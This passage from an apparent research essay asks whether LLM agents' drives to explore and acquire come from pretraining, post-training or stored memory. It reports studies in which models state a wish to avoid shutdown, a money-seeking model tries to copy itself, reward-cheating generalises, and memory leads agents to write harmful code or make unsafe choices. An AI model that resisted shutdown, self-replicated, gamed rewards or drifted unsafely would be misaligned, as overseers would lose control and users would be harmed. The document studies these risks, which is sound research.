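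Engländer and colleagues tested this more directly by telling gpt-oss-120b to find the solution file and run it, which it did in 95% of runs. This shows that it was able to use the file, but noticing that something matters is also a skill, and the instruction made noticing unnecessary. The researchers define curiosity as a "capability" in one place and a "tendency" in another. In another test, they asked the agent, after it had found the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, without naming the file. Its rate of use rose from 37% to 53%. So the agent could often recognise the file's value when asked to reflect, but in many runs it still didn't use the file.

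The data-selection experiment allows a similar comparison. In two of its conditions, the same model had access to earlier research methods. It tried new kinds of method in 38% of rounds when using the earlier methods was optional and in 67% when it was required. The model was therefore able to try new kinds of method more often than it chose to.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general method. It measures a model's abilities on small subtasks, then checks whether the model fully uses them in a larger task that needs them all. Most models did not, especially when gathering information. This is good evidence that the models lack something besides skill, although combining several abilities may itself be a skill that the subtasks don't measure.

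The balance between discovery and application may also shift as models improve. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) gave agents problems in Minecraft that required them to discover something and then apply it, and the best succeeded 26% of the time. By helping with one stage at a time, the researchers found that most models had the most trouble applying what they knew, while the leading models increasingly had trouble with the first step, identifying what they didn't know.

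Counting attempts is a simpler way to separate persistence from skill, because even a poor experimenter can keep experimenting. In the alien market, most models stopped early, and the researchers say that pushing them to continue is a workable fix. Voyager's loop automatically pushed GPT-4 to continue, so we can't tell from the length of its runs whether GPT-4 would have continued on its own.

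## Whether the tendencies come from pretraining or later training

Proponents of the elicitation view usually attribute a model's tendencies to the human writing it was pretrained on, as Masumori and Ikegami do for the models in their energy simulation. But those models had also been through post-training, as had Voyager's GPT-4 and nearly every other model tested so far, so a tendency they all share could come from either stage.

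Where the tendencies come from affects what a developer could do about an acquisitive model. If they come from post-training, changing the examples or rewards might remove them. Tendencies from pretraining would probably appear in any model trained on similar text, including base models.

### Three possible origins

One explanation, which can be called the *imitation account*, is that models pick up the tendency in pretraining, from text by and about people who want things. If so, a base model in Voyager's scaffold should explore about as much as GPT-4 did, provided the prompt reads like the record of an ambitious player. If the record didn't suggest any particular kind of player, the model's aims should vary from run to run, because pretraining text also describes people who are content with what they have.

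On the *assistant account*, the tendency comes from teaching a model to be a helpful character. People who write or rate sample answers may prefer an assistant that suggests a next step to one that answers and stops. Training could turn that preference into a habit of always finding more to do. A base model would lack this habit, so under a neutral prompt it should do less than its post-trained version. It could still play an ambitious miner if the prompt described one.

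On the *long-task account*, the tendencies come from reinforcement learning on long jobs, such as repairing software, where the model gets a reward only if the job succeeds. Opening more files, running another test and keeping notes all make success more likely, so training would strengthen these habits, and they might carry over to situations where they aren't needed. If so, base models and models trained only for chat should give up sooner. A reader's comment on the forum version of Marks and colleagues' post raises a related possibility, citing *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which this kind of training comes to outweigh pretraining and distorts the model's existing character.

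The long-task account probably can't explain Voyager, since the reinforcement learning that OpenAI describes for GPT-4 used human feedback on answers. It might help explain why o3 and GPT-5, both later reasoning models, took up projects when left alone. The accounts can also be combined, because rewards may strengthen habits that a model first learned from people.

### What models say they would do

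The earliest comparisons used written questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used questions written by language models to compare models of different sizes and with different amounts of training from human feedback. Larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources and protect their goals. More training from human feedback increased the stated desire to avoid being shut down. This seems to offer only limited support for the assistant account, because the questions asked about such desires directly and gave the models no task to perform.

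In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He et al. (2025) looked for *instrumental* behaviour, meaning steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. They expected more of it from models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, than from models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model with the goal of making money began trying to copy itself. But both groups of models had been through post-training, so comparing them gives little evidence about what pretraining contributes.

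Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the test that He and colleagues had introduced, InstrumentalEval, on base models as well. It consists of 76 written scenarios about matters such as evading shutdown, hacking and self-replication. He gave them to three versions of Qwen3: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. Each scenario ended with one of two short additions. One told the model to put finishing its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown and copying itself. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour:

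| Qwen3 version | Addition encouraging it | Addition forbidding it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4 billion, instruction-following | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4 billion, thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30 billion, base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30 billion, instruction-following | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30 billion, thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

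Post-training raised the rate of instrumental behaviour when the prompt encouraged it and lowered the rate when the prompt forbade it. If post-training had simply added a leaning towards such behaviour, both rates should have risen. It mostly added obedience, which fits the scaffold view of post-trained models better than either the assistant account or the long-task account. The thinking versions don't support the long-task account either, since under encouragement the smaller one scored higher than its instruction-following counterpart and the larger one scored lower.

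The base models still showed the behavior about a quarter of the time under the prompt forbidding it, which could mean that they had learned a tendency from human text that the prompt didn't suppress. Hoscilowicz suggests instead that base models follow instructions less reliably. His percentages also exclude unusable answers, such as gibberish and repetition, which only base models produced. The smaller base model's 65.9% matches 29 out of 44 answers, so it seems to have given no usable answer in more than a third of the scenarios.

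The study measured the model's answers, not its actions, and both prompts gave the model a goal. A neutral prompt would best separate the three accounts, but the study didn't include one.

### Changing the text a model learns from

A more direct way to test the imitation account is to change the corpus and see whether the model changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

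The researchers then gave the base models scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations from some of the questions but not others:

| What the model had read | Chose the bad action, situations in the documents | Chose the bad action, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
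| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI clearly changed the answers, including in situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% may not reflect much of a tendency to choose it.

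Part of the effect of pretraining survived post-training on sample conversations and preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained with extra documents about bad AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Documents about bad AI made a model behave worse after post-training only when Tice and colleagues added them late in pretraining.

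These results show that pretraining can shape a model's answers about seeking resources or power. The prompt didn't supply those answers, because the questions described a situation without telling the model which action to prefer. But the results don't show that pretraining makes an agent explore or collect. The scores combine questions about resources and power with questions about other topics, such as deception and flattery. The models were also too weak to run as agents, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks.

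### When later training disagrees

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether a motive learned from documents survives later training. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work regardless of price, or it can choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained base models on documents describing one kind of clerk or the other. They next taught the models to follow instructions, and then showed them 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the price led to the same choice.

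The researchers then gave the models assignments in which the two motives conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about charter-following clerks, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit-seeking ones. The later examples were consistent with either motive, so the documents determined which one the model usually acted on. The imitation account depends on documents having this effect.

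The effect was easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 164 of the final examples (2%) with ones favouring the other motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model's preference for the cheapest crew fell to 46%. In conversation, however, the altered charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a questionnaire would have missed the change in its behaviour.

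Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a version of Gemma 4, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after training on examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though either motive would have earned the same reward. The models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the researchers let a charter model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew. This suggests that reinforcement learning can favour a motive that nobody intended to reward. It needn't mean that rewards make models greedy, because comparing prices is easier than applying a charter.

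A tendency from pretraining might therefore last only where post-training does little to change it. Presumably few of GPT-4's post-training examples concerned what to mine next, so a tendency learned from human text could well have survived there. Baines and colleagues found that charter rules carried over only partly when they appeared in the documents but not in the final examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

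Results from AI companies also differ on how long such effects last. Baines and colleagues cite a study by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in which documents about good conduct improved behaviour in agentic tests and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. They also cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the effects tended to disappear when the researchers trained the models to reason.

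Pretraining-style text may also influence what a model learns from rewards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat for rewards and then misbehaved more widely. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports no such protection from about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as a useful way to expose faults. Its model, Llama 3.3 70B, had already been through post-training, which may have limited the documents' effect.

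### Whether a base model can run an agent

All of this evidence comes from answers or single choices. To compare the three accounts properly, researchers would have to run a base model in an agent's loop. An obvious objection is that the model would fail for reasons unrelated to its drive to explore and acquire. It might gather nothing because it wrote commands in the wrong format, repeated itself or started writing a different document.

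Until recently, specialists agreed with this objection. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, wrote that testing base models on complete agent tasks was "not feasible". They instead turned records of successful agents into multiple-choice and fill-in questions, usually with three worked examples in the prompt. Such questions can test whether a model recognises a good next step, but not whether it would keep taking steps.

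A year later, a largely overlapping team found a way to do it. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented each task as an unfinished log of reasoning, commands and computer output. The model writes some reasoning and a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the log, and the model continues from there, with its weights unchanged.

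Each log began with three steps by a post-trained model, such as looking through the folders, to show the base model how to proceed without revealing the solution. The program also gave the base model one hint if it tried to finish before editing anything, and another if it kept repeating a command.

With this help, six base models fixed between 7% and 38% of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified on a single attempt. On a sample of 100 tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with the log format but only 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a strict data format. A researcher who had tried only JSON might have concluded that the model couldn't act as an agent.

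The three opening steps come from a busy, post-trained agent, so a base model that continues them may be copying that agent's persistence rather than showing a drive of its own. In the mixture model, the steps are evidence for an industrious type. The hint against finishing early also pushes the model to carry on. However, the opening steps weren't essential. Without them, Qwen solved 24% of the sample, down from 33%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 28%, down from 42%.

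### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of two models on the same software repairs. These are actions in an environment, and the prompt named the goal:

| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 99.8% |
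| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Declared the work finished | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |

Base models already did much of what an agent does, including testing their own work, so pretraining supplies some of this behavior as well as knowledge. But post-trained models were about twice as likely to try again after a failure. The long-task account predicts this kind of persistence, and the assistant account might too. Ability could also explain some of the difference, since a model that can't identify what went wrong has nothing new to try.

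The last row is relevant to endless accumulation because it shows that post-trained models were much more likely to announce that they had finished. Whatever post-training did for their persistence, it also helped them stop. MiMo's base version often failed by continuing to look through files without ever editing any. A measure of drive that counted exploratory steps would have rated that model highly, although it was probably just stuck.

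The base models also rarely looked for help outside the task. Of 24,000 runs by six base models, only 144 included an attempt to use the network, and in 17 of those the model seemed to be searching for a ready-made solution. This is slight evidence against a general tendency to seek extra resources, but there is no matching count for the post-trained versions.

Qin and colleagues warn that this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the base models used the adapted scaffold, with its hints and opening steps, while the post-trained models used the original one.

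The base models may not be purely products of human writing either. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues followed their own model through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% in the stage when they first added records resembling an agent's work, although they also began training it on longer texts then. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a base model deliberately made this way, by continuing pretraining on material about agents. A recent base model that explores may therefore be imitating earlier AI agents rather than people.

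### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have run a Voyager-style curriculum with both the base and post-trained versions of the same model, or to have left a base model in a loop without a task, as Szeider did with post-trained models.

Such a study is now practical, but using the same scaffold for both versions wouldn't by itself make it fair. A chat format would handicap the base model. A log format might handicap the post-trained one, because post-trained models tend to act like base models outside a chat and could lose any habits that belong to the assistant character.

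Researchers could run both versions in both formats. Base models can hold a conversation if the prompt contains enough examples, and Marks and colleagues mention an early case that used fourteen sample conversations. The examples would have to show an assistant that sometimes suggests more work and sometimes says that nothing more is needed. Otherwise, the examples would introduce the tendency being tested.

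The rest of the design could follow the test that removes the goal text, letting models answer "nothing" and counting the tasks each one proposes. If the base model proposed gathering as often as its post-trained version in both formats, that would favour the imitation account. If only the post-trained model did so, and only in a chat, that would favour the assistant account. Testing the long-task account would require a third version of the same model, saved after chat training but before reinforcement learning on long tasks. Companies rarely release that version, so outside researchers might have to train their own.

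## When stored text and code act like changed weights

An agent's tendencies can change without training. Voyager's stored text and code grew throughout each run while GPT-4's weights stayed the same, and supporters of the system view can count that growth as a change in the agent. If a note in a file could do everything a weight change can, knowing that an agent's weights are fixed would be little help in working out where its drive lies.

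### One weight change for each query

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In an *attention* layer, the model combines the piece of text it is processing (the query) with information from the rest of the context. The output is a list of numbers, which the next layer multiplies by a grid of weights, W.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding text to the context has the same effect on this calculation as changing W. Let a be the attention output for a query without the added text, and a′ the output with it. Then:

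W a′ = (W + D) a, where D = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row instead of a column, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying D by a gives W(a′ − a), which is exactly the difference the added text made.

In the simplest case, W is the identity, a grid that leaves every list of numbers unchanged. Suppose a query gives a = (1, 0) without the context and a′ = (1, 1) with it. Then a′ − a is (0, 1) and |a|² is 1, so D has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). W + D has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by a gives (1, 1), which is a′.

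Now suppose another query gives a = (0, 1) without the context and a′ = (0, 2) with it. The D from the first query has no effect here, so the result would stay at (0, 1). This query needs a different D, with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

Adding the two changes works for both queries. But suppose the context doesn't affect a third query, so that a and a′ are both (1, 1). The combined change would turn (1, 1) into (1, 3). No other single change works for all three queries, because the first two already determine all four numbers in the grid. The context is therefore equivalent to a separate weight change for each query, not one lasting change to the model.

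The formula works only if a is not all zeros and the attention output goes straight into W. Most language models have *skip connections*, which also carry the attention output around the next layer. Matching the context in such a model would require adding a′ − a to another set of weights and making separate changes in every layer. Many grids would satisfy the equation for a given query, and the formula gives the smallest. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version on a ten-layer network trained on linear regression, a simple statistical task. The outputs of the two calculations agreed to about a millionth.

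The model never makes these changes. Dherin and colleagues call them implicit because they belong to an equivalent calculation that no computer performs.

As long as a text stays in the context, the model's output is what a model with different weights would have produced without it. Fixed weights are therefore a weak reason to think an agent's tendencies are fixed. But the result doesn't show that a context can give a model a goal, because the equation holds for any text, whether a shopping list or Voyager's goal text, and for any weights, even the random ones a network has before training.

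### From a stored note to a trained habit

Developers can make an agent's experience last in several ways, some of which act more like changed weights than others. The least permanent is retrieval, as in Voyager's skill library. A retrieved program affects only the calls that receive it, and D is zero in every other call.

A more lasting method is to rewrite an agent's prompts based on its experience. Omran, Lanka and colleagues (2026) do this for an assistant that learns a user's preferences in *Muscle Memory for Agents*. They object to retrieval because the model has to work out what its notes imply each time. Their system searches a user's past conversations for recurring requests, such as a café owner's questions about cash flow. It then writes a separate agent for each kind of request, with the user's preferences in the prompt. When a new message matches one of these kinds, that agent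 answers instead of the general assistant.

No weights change, although the name suggests training. Omran and colleagues built 23 such agents for five simulated users and tested them in 90 new conversations, 50 of which resembled the earlier ones. An agent took over in 36 of those 50, and a judging model preferred its answers to the ordinary assistant's in 32 cases. On a scale from 1 to 4, the personalisation score rose from 1.67 to 3.72, while accuracy fell from 3.92 to 3.64. The agents sometimes made up technical details, which in one case produced code that crashed.

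These results come from simulated users, and models from one family (Google's Gemini) did both the work and the judging. Unlike a habit in the weights, a compiled prompt depends on a separate program to recognise when it should be used, and the results show that this can fail. The agents failed to activate in 14 of the conversations they were meant for, and activated in 8 of the 40 they weren't meant for.

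In *context distillation*, developers train a model to give the same answers without a certain text in its context as it gives with it, so they can then delete the text. Dherin and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. For a fixed context, they calculated the separate weight changes for up to 100 queries, then found the single lasting change that came closest to reproducing them all. The more queries they used, the closer the altered network came to answering as if it still had the context, even on new queries. So one lasting change can be a good approximation even when no exact match exists. But this was a one-layer network doing linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model that has absorbed a goal.

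Developers can also *fine-tune* a model (train it further) on records of an agent's own work. *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewriting prompts. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B and kept its memory in files that it could read, search and write. It played Crafter, MiniHack (a set of short dungeon puzzles) and NetHack (a long dungeon game that takes people years to master).

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 read complete records of the agent's games and revise its prompts, code and file formats. They kept a revision only if the agent then made more progress on average. Next, Claude Opus 4.7 picked out the agent's own good decisions about memory, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on them. The fine-tuned copy handled the memory files, while the original Qwen continued to choose the moves. The table gives the average progress through each game, with standard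 errors:

| Game | Original prompts and files | Revised prompts and files | Revised, plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 25.0% (± 5.5) | 47.3% (± 2.1) | 51.4% (± 3.8) |
| MiniHack | 7.5% (± 4.2) | 27.5% (± 7.1) | 30.0% (± 7.3) |
| NetHack | 0.42% (± 0.37) | 1.57% (± 0.35) | 1.85% (± 0.44) |

The revisions, which did not change the weights, produced between 80% and 89% of the total gain. The further gains from fine-tuning are small enough that they could be due to chance.

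Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better memory, but some of it may have come from a clearer goal stored in that memory. In the revised files for NetHack, a model wrote a strategy note stating the game's main objective, which is to find the stairs and go down. The researchers explain that this saved the agent from having to rediscover the goal in each game.

Fine-tuning had a clearer effect on the agent's habits. The revised prompts encouraged it to search its files before adding to them. In NetHack, fine-tuning reduced the number of times the agent wrote to its files per search from 4.66 to 1.31. The ratio also fell in MiniHack, from 2.89 to 0.82, and in Crafter, from 0.84 to 0.39. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model had internalised the habit. The prompts stayed the same in this comparison, so the change must come from the weights. But the prompts still encouraged the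 habit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agent would keep it without them.

### How behaviour changes as memory builds up

These experiments mostly measured how well agents performed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, provide better evidence that memory can change what an agent is inclined to do. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software repairs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. Without changing the model's weights, they then added those strategies to the agent's context and asked it to write harmful code.

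Another experiment used 40 short histories written for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and how well people had rated them, and ended with a new request. One medical agent's history showed success with reassuring patients. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

The researchers also tried telling the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide for themselves:

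| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent succeeded in writing harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe choices in the 40 histories, on average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

These are large changes for an agent with fixed weights. The coding result is more surprising because the agent had learned its strategies from ordinary software repairs. Its cause is unclear. The strategies may have made the agent readier to complete any coding task, or a longer context full of technical advice may have distracted the model from the harm. A control with an equal amount of unrelated text would have helped distinguish these explanations. In the 40 histories, the researchers chose memories that made an unsafe shortcut look successful, so the 71.8% shows how strongly agents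 can follow such a record, not how often they would build one themselves.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build a record over 100 simulated conversations and tested the agent after every ten. It behaved safely until about the 60th conversation, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By contrast, when a model trained itself on tasks it had generated, its safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A single stored episode can affect an agent's behaviour every time the agent retrieves it, while a single training step usually changes the weights only slightly.

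*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a control that the coding experiment lacked. The researchers measured how much biased memories worsened an agent's use of its tools, then subtracted the effect of neutral memories. An effect remained in every model they tested, and it was close to its maximum even when only a small fraction of the memories were biased. So the content of a memory matters, as well as the extra text it adds.

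Stored memories can cause problems even when nobody means harm. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines agents that read and write their own files across sessions. In its experiments, every interaction that goes into the files is harmless, so a filter for malicious content would find nothing to remove. The problems start when an agent takes a preference or procedure from one situation and applies it in another where it doesn't belong.

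An agent could become acquisitive in the same way. If its files recorded many tasks in which gathering more had led to success, it might start gathering where nobody wanted it to. However, none of these studies measured exploring or gathering, and the customer-service agent started giving money away rather than acquiring it.

### Where the likeness fails

Memory can therefore do some of what training does, including changing an agent's habits. But weights and stores differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to find or remove a drive:

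| | Weights | Stored text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read them? | Nobody can read a tendency directly from the numbers, so people mostly have to test the model's behaviour. | Anyone with access to the files can read them, though it is harder to predict their effect. |
| Can people wipe them? | People can return to an earlier saved version, but removing one tendency usually takes more training, with uncertain results. | People can delete one entry or all of them, if they know where every copy is. |
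| Do they move to another model? | Generally not, unless the other model has the same structure. | Yes, though another model may interpret them differently. |
| Do they act on every input? | Yes. | Only when the scaffold puts them in the context or runs them. |
| Who wrote them? | A training process, from data and rewards that developers chose. | Developers, users, other models or the agent itself. |

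Shao and colleagues traced the customer-service agent's collapse to a particular refund because they could read its stored logs. They could not have found the cause of the gradual decline during self-training by reading the weights. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, points out that a readable memory can still mislead reviewers, who can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. The entry about the refund probably looked harmless when the agent wrote it.

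Changes to a model's weights can sometimes be undone easily. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original ones alone, so deleting the added set would restore the original model exactly. A tendency that came from pretraining can't be removed this way because it isn't stored in a separate set of weights.

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well memories move between models. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), one model writes the memory and another reads it. The paper compares four ways of storing the same experience and measures separately what is lost in writing, retrieving and reading. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports a pilot study of 176 stored memories, with models from three families, in which removing ambiguities from a memory before storing it did not significantly reduce how much the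 facts drifted from one model to another. Both studies test whether information survives the move. AutoGPT improved when it was given Voyager's skill library, which suggests that agents can share skills, but both agents ran on GPT-4. A goal might be harder to move to a different model than a fact or a program, because its effect depends on what the new model tends to do with it.

The difference between who wrote the weights and who wrote the memory is less sharp than it looks in the table. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on text it had produced, with Claude selecting the examples, so the agent helped shape its own weights. Claude also wrote part of the agent's memory through its revisions.

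For the question of drive, the most important difference is probably that weights act on every input, while stored text and code may act only when retrieved. When Voyager proposed tasks, its goal text was as constant as the weights, but the stored programs it used changed with each search. Muscle Memory's task-specific agents run only when a request matches, but they all share a profile of how the user likes to communicate. A preference for collecting would affect far more of an agent's behaviour if a developer put it in a shared profile like this than in one note among thousands.

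### Restoring the prompt and wiping the memory

If a store holds a goal, deleting the store should remove the goal. Tallam tested a related idea on a GPT-4.1 mini agent whose prompt described it as careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to concise and decisive, then let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, he restored the original description but left the memories in place.

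Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security update when information was missing. On the scale for decisiveness, the agent scored 2.0 at the start and 7.0 with the new description, with or without the memories. After Tallam restored the old description, it still scored 5.4. About two thirds of the change had survived:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

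This shows that editing an agent's stated aims may not be enough to change its behaviour, which is a problem for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument. The reason is fairly simple, though. The memories recorded that users wanted quick, confident answers, so the agent still had that instruction in another file. Someone who read and edited both files could have removed it.

Tallam's follow-up shows how easily such a test can mislead. Using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, he replaced the memories with 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to being decisive. After he restored the original description, the answers were still, on average, 78% and 80% as far from the originals in meaning as they had been with the edited description and the memories. Tallam says the experiment can't distinguish whether the memories carried the change forward or adding any text to the context produces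 different answers.

He did not test restoring the description and wiping the memory together. He notes that with a fixed model, doing both would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. Its behaviour would have to return to where it began, apart from random variation.

The same reasoning applies to tests for a drive. Researchers learn no more from erasing all of a fixed-weight agent's stored text and code than from starting a new agent, unless the old one has also changed its surroundings, as Voyager did by filling chests and its inventory. They could learn more by erasing only part of what is stored, such as the list of completed tasks, and seeing whether the agent still looked for new ones. None of these deletions would undo a change to the weights.

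### Transplanting a memory

Moving one agent's memory into another tests whether the memory is enough to produce a tendency, which wiping the memory can't show. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports this test in a simulated society of fifty agents, all using the same Qwen model. Each agent had a fixed character description and a memory it wrote itself, and could post publicly, send private messages or join groups. The researchers gave the agents no task.

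In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian character. They then copied the agents and swapped either the copies' character descriptions or their memories. Each copy answered personality questions, and the researchers turned the answers into 105 measures. Across twenty pairings with ordinary agents, receiving the authoritarian agent's memory moved an ordinary agent about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian one on these measures, and receiving its character description moved an ordinary agent almost as far.

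The two effects add up to more than 100%, so the memory and the description probably carried some of the same information. That would make sense, because an authoritarian agent had written the memory.

Personality questions can be a poor guide to what agents do, but the researchers also swapped two agents' memories and recent conversations, then restarted the society. From its next turn, each agent behaved more like the other, despite keeping its own character description. Since the weights were identical throughout, the stored text must have caused the difference.

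This is good evidence that a memory can carry a character from one agent to another, but it is limited to one model, one simulated society and, in the twenty pairings, one authoritarian donor with an extreme personality. A milder agent's memory might have much less influence.

None of these researchers tried to transfer a goal from one agent to another through memory. They could do so by copying the memory of an agent with an acquisitive goal into a new agent whose prompt has no goal, and giving a comparison agent an equally long memory about something else. If only the agent with the acquisitive memory began to gather things, the stored text would be enough to produce the drive, at least in that model.

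The researchers would have to check the copied files for sentences that state the goal, like the strategy note in NetHack. Otherwise they might only be moving the goal text from one file to another. The result would be more interesting if the memory contained only a record of things gathered and the new agent kept gathering.
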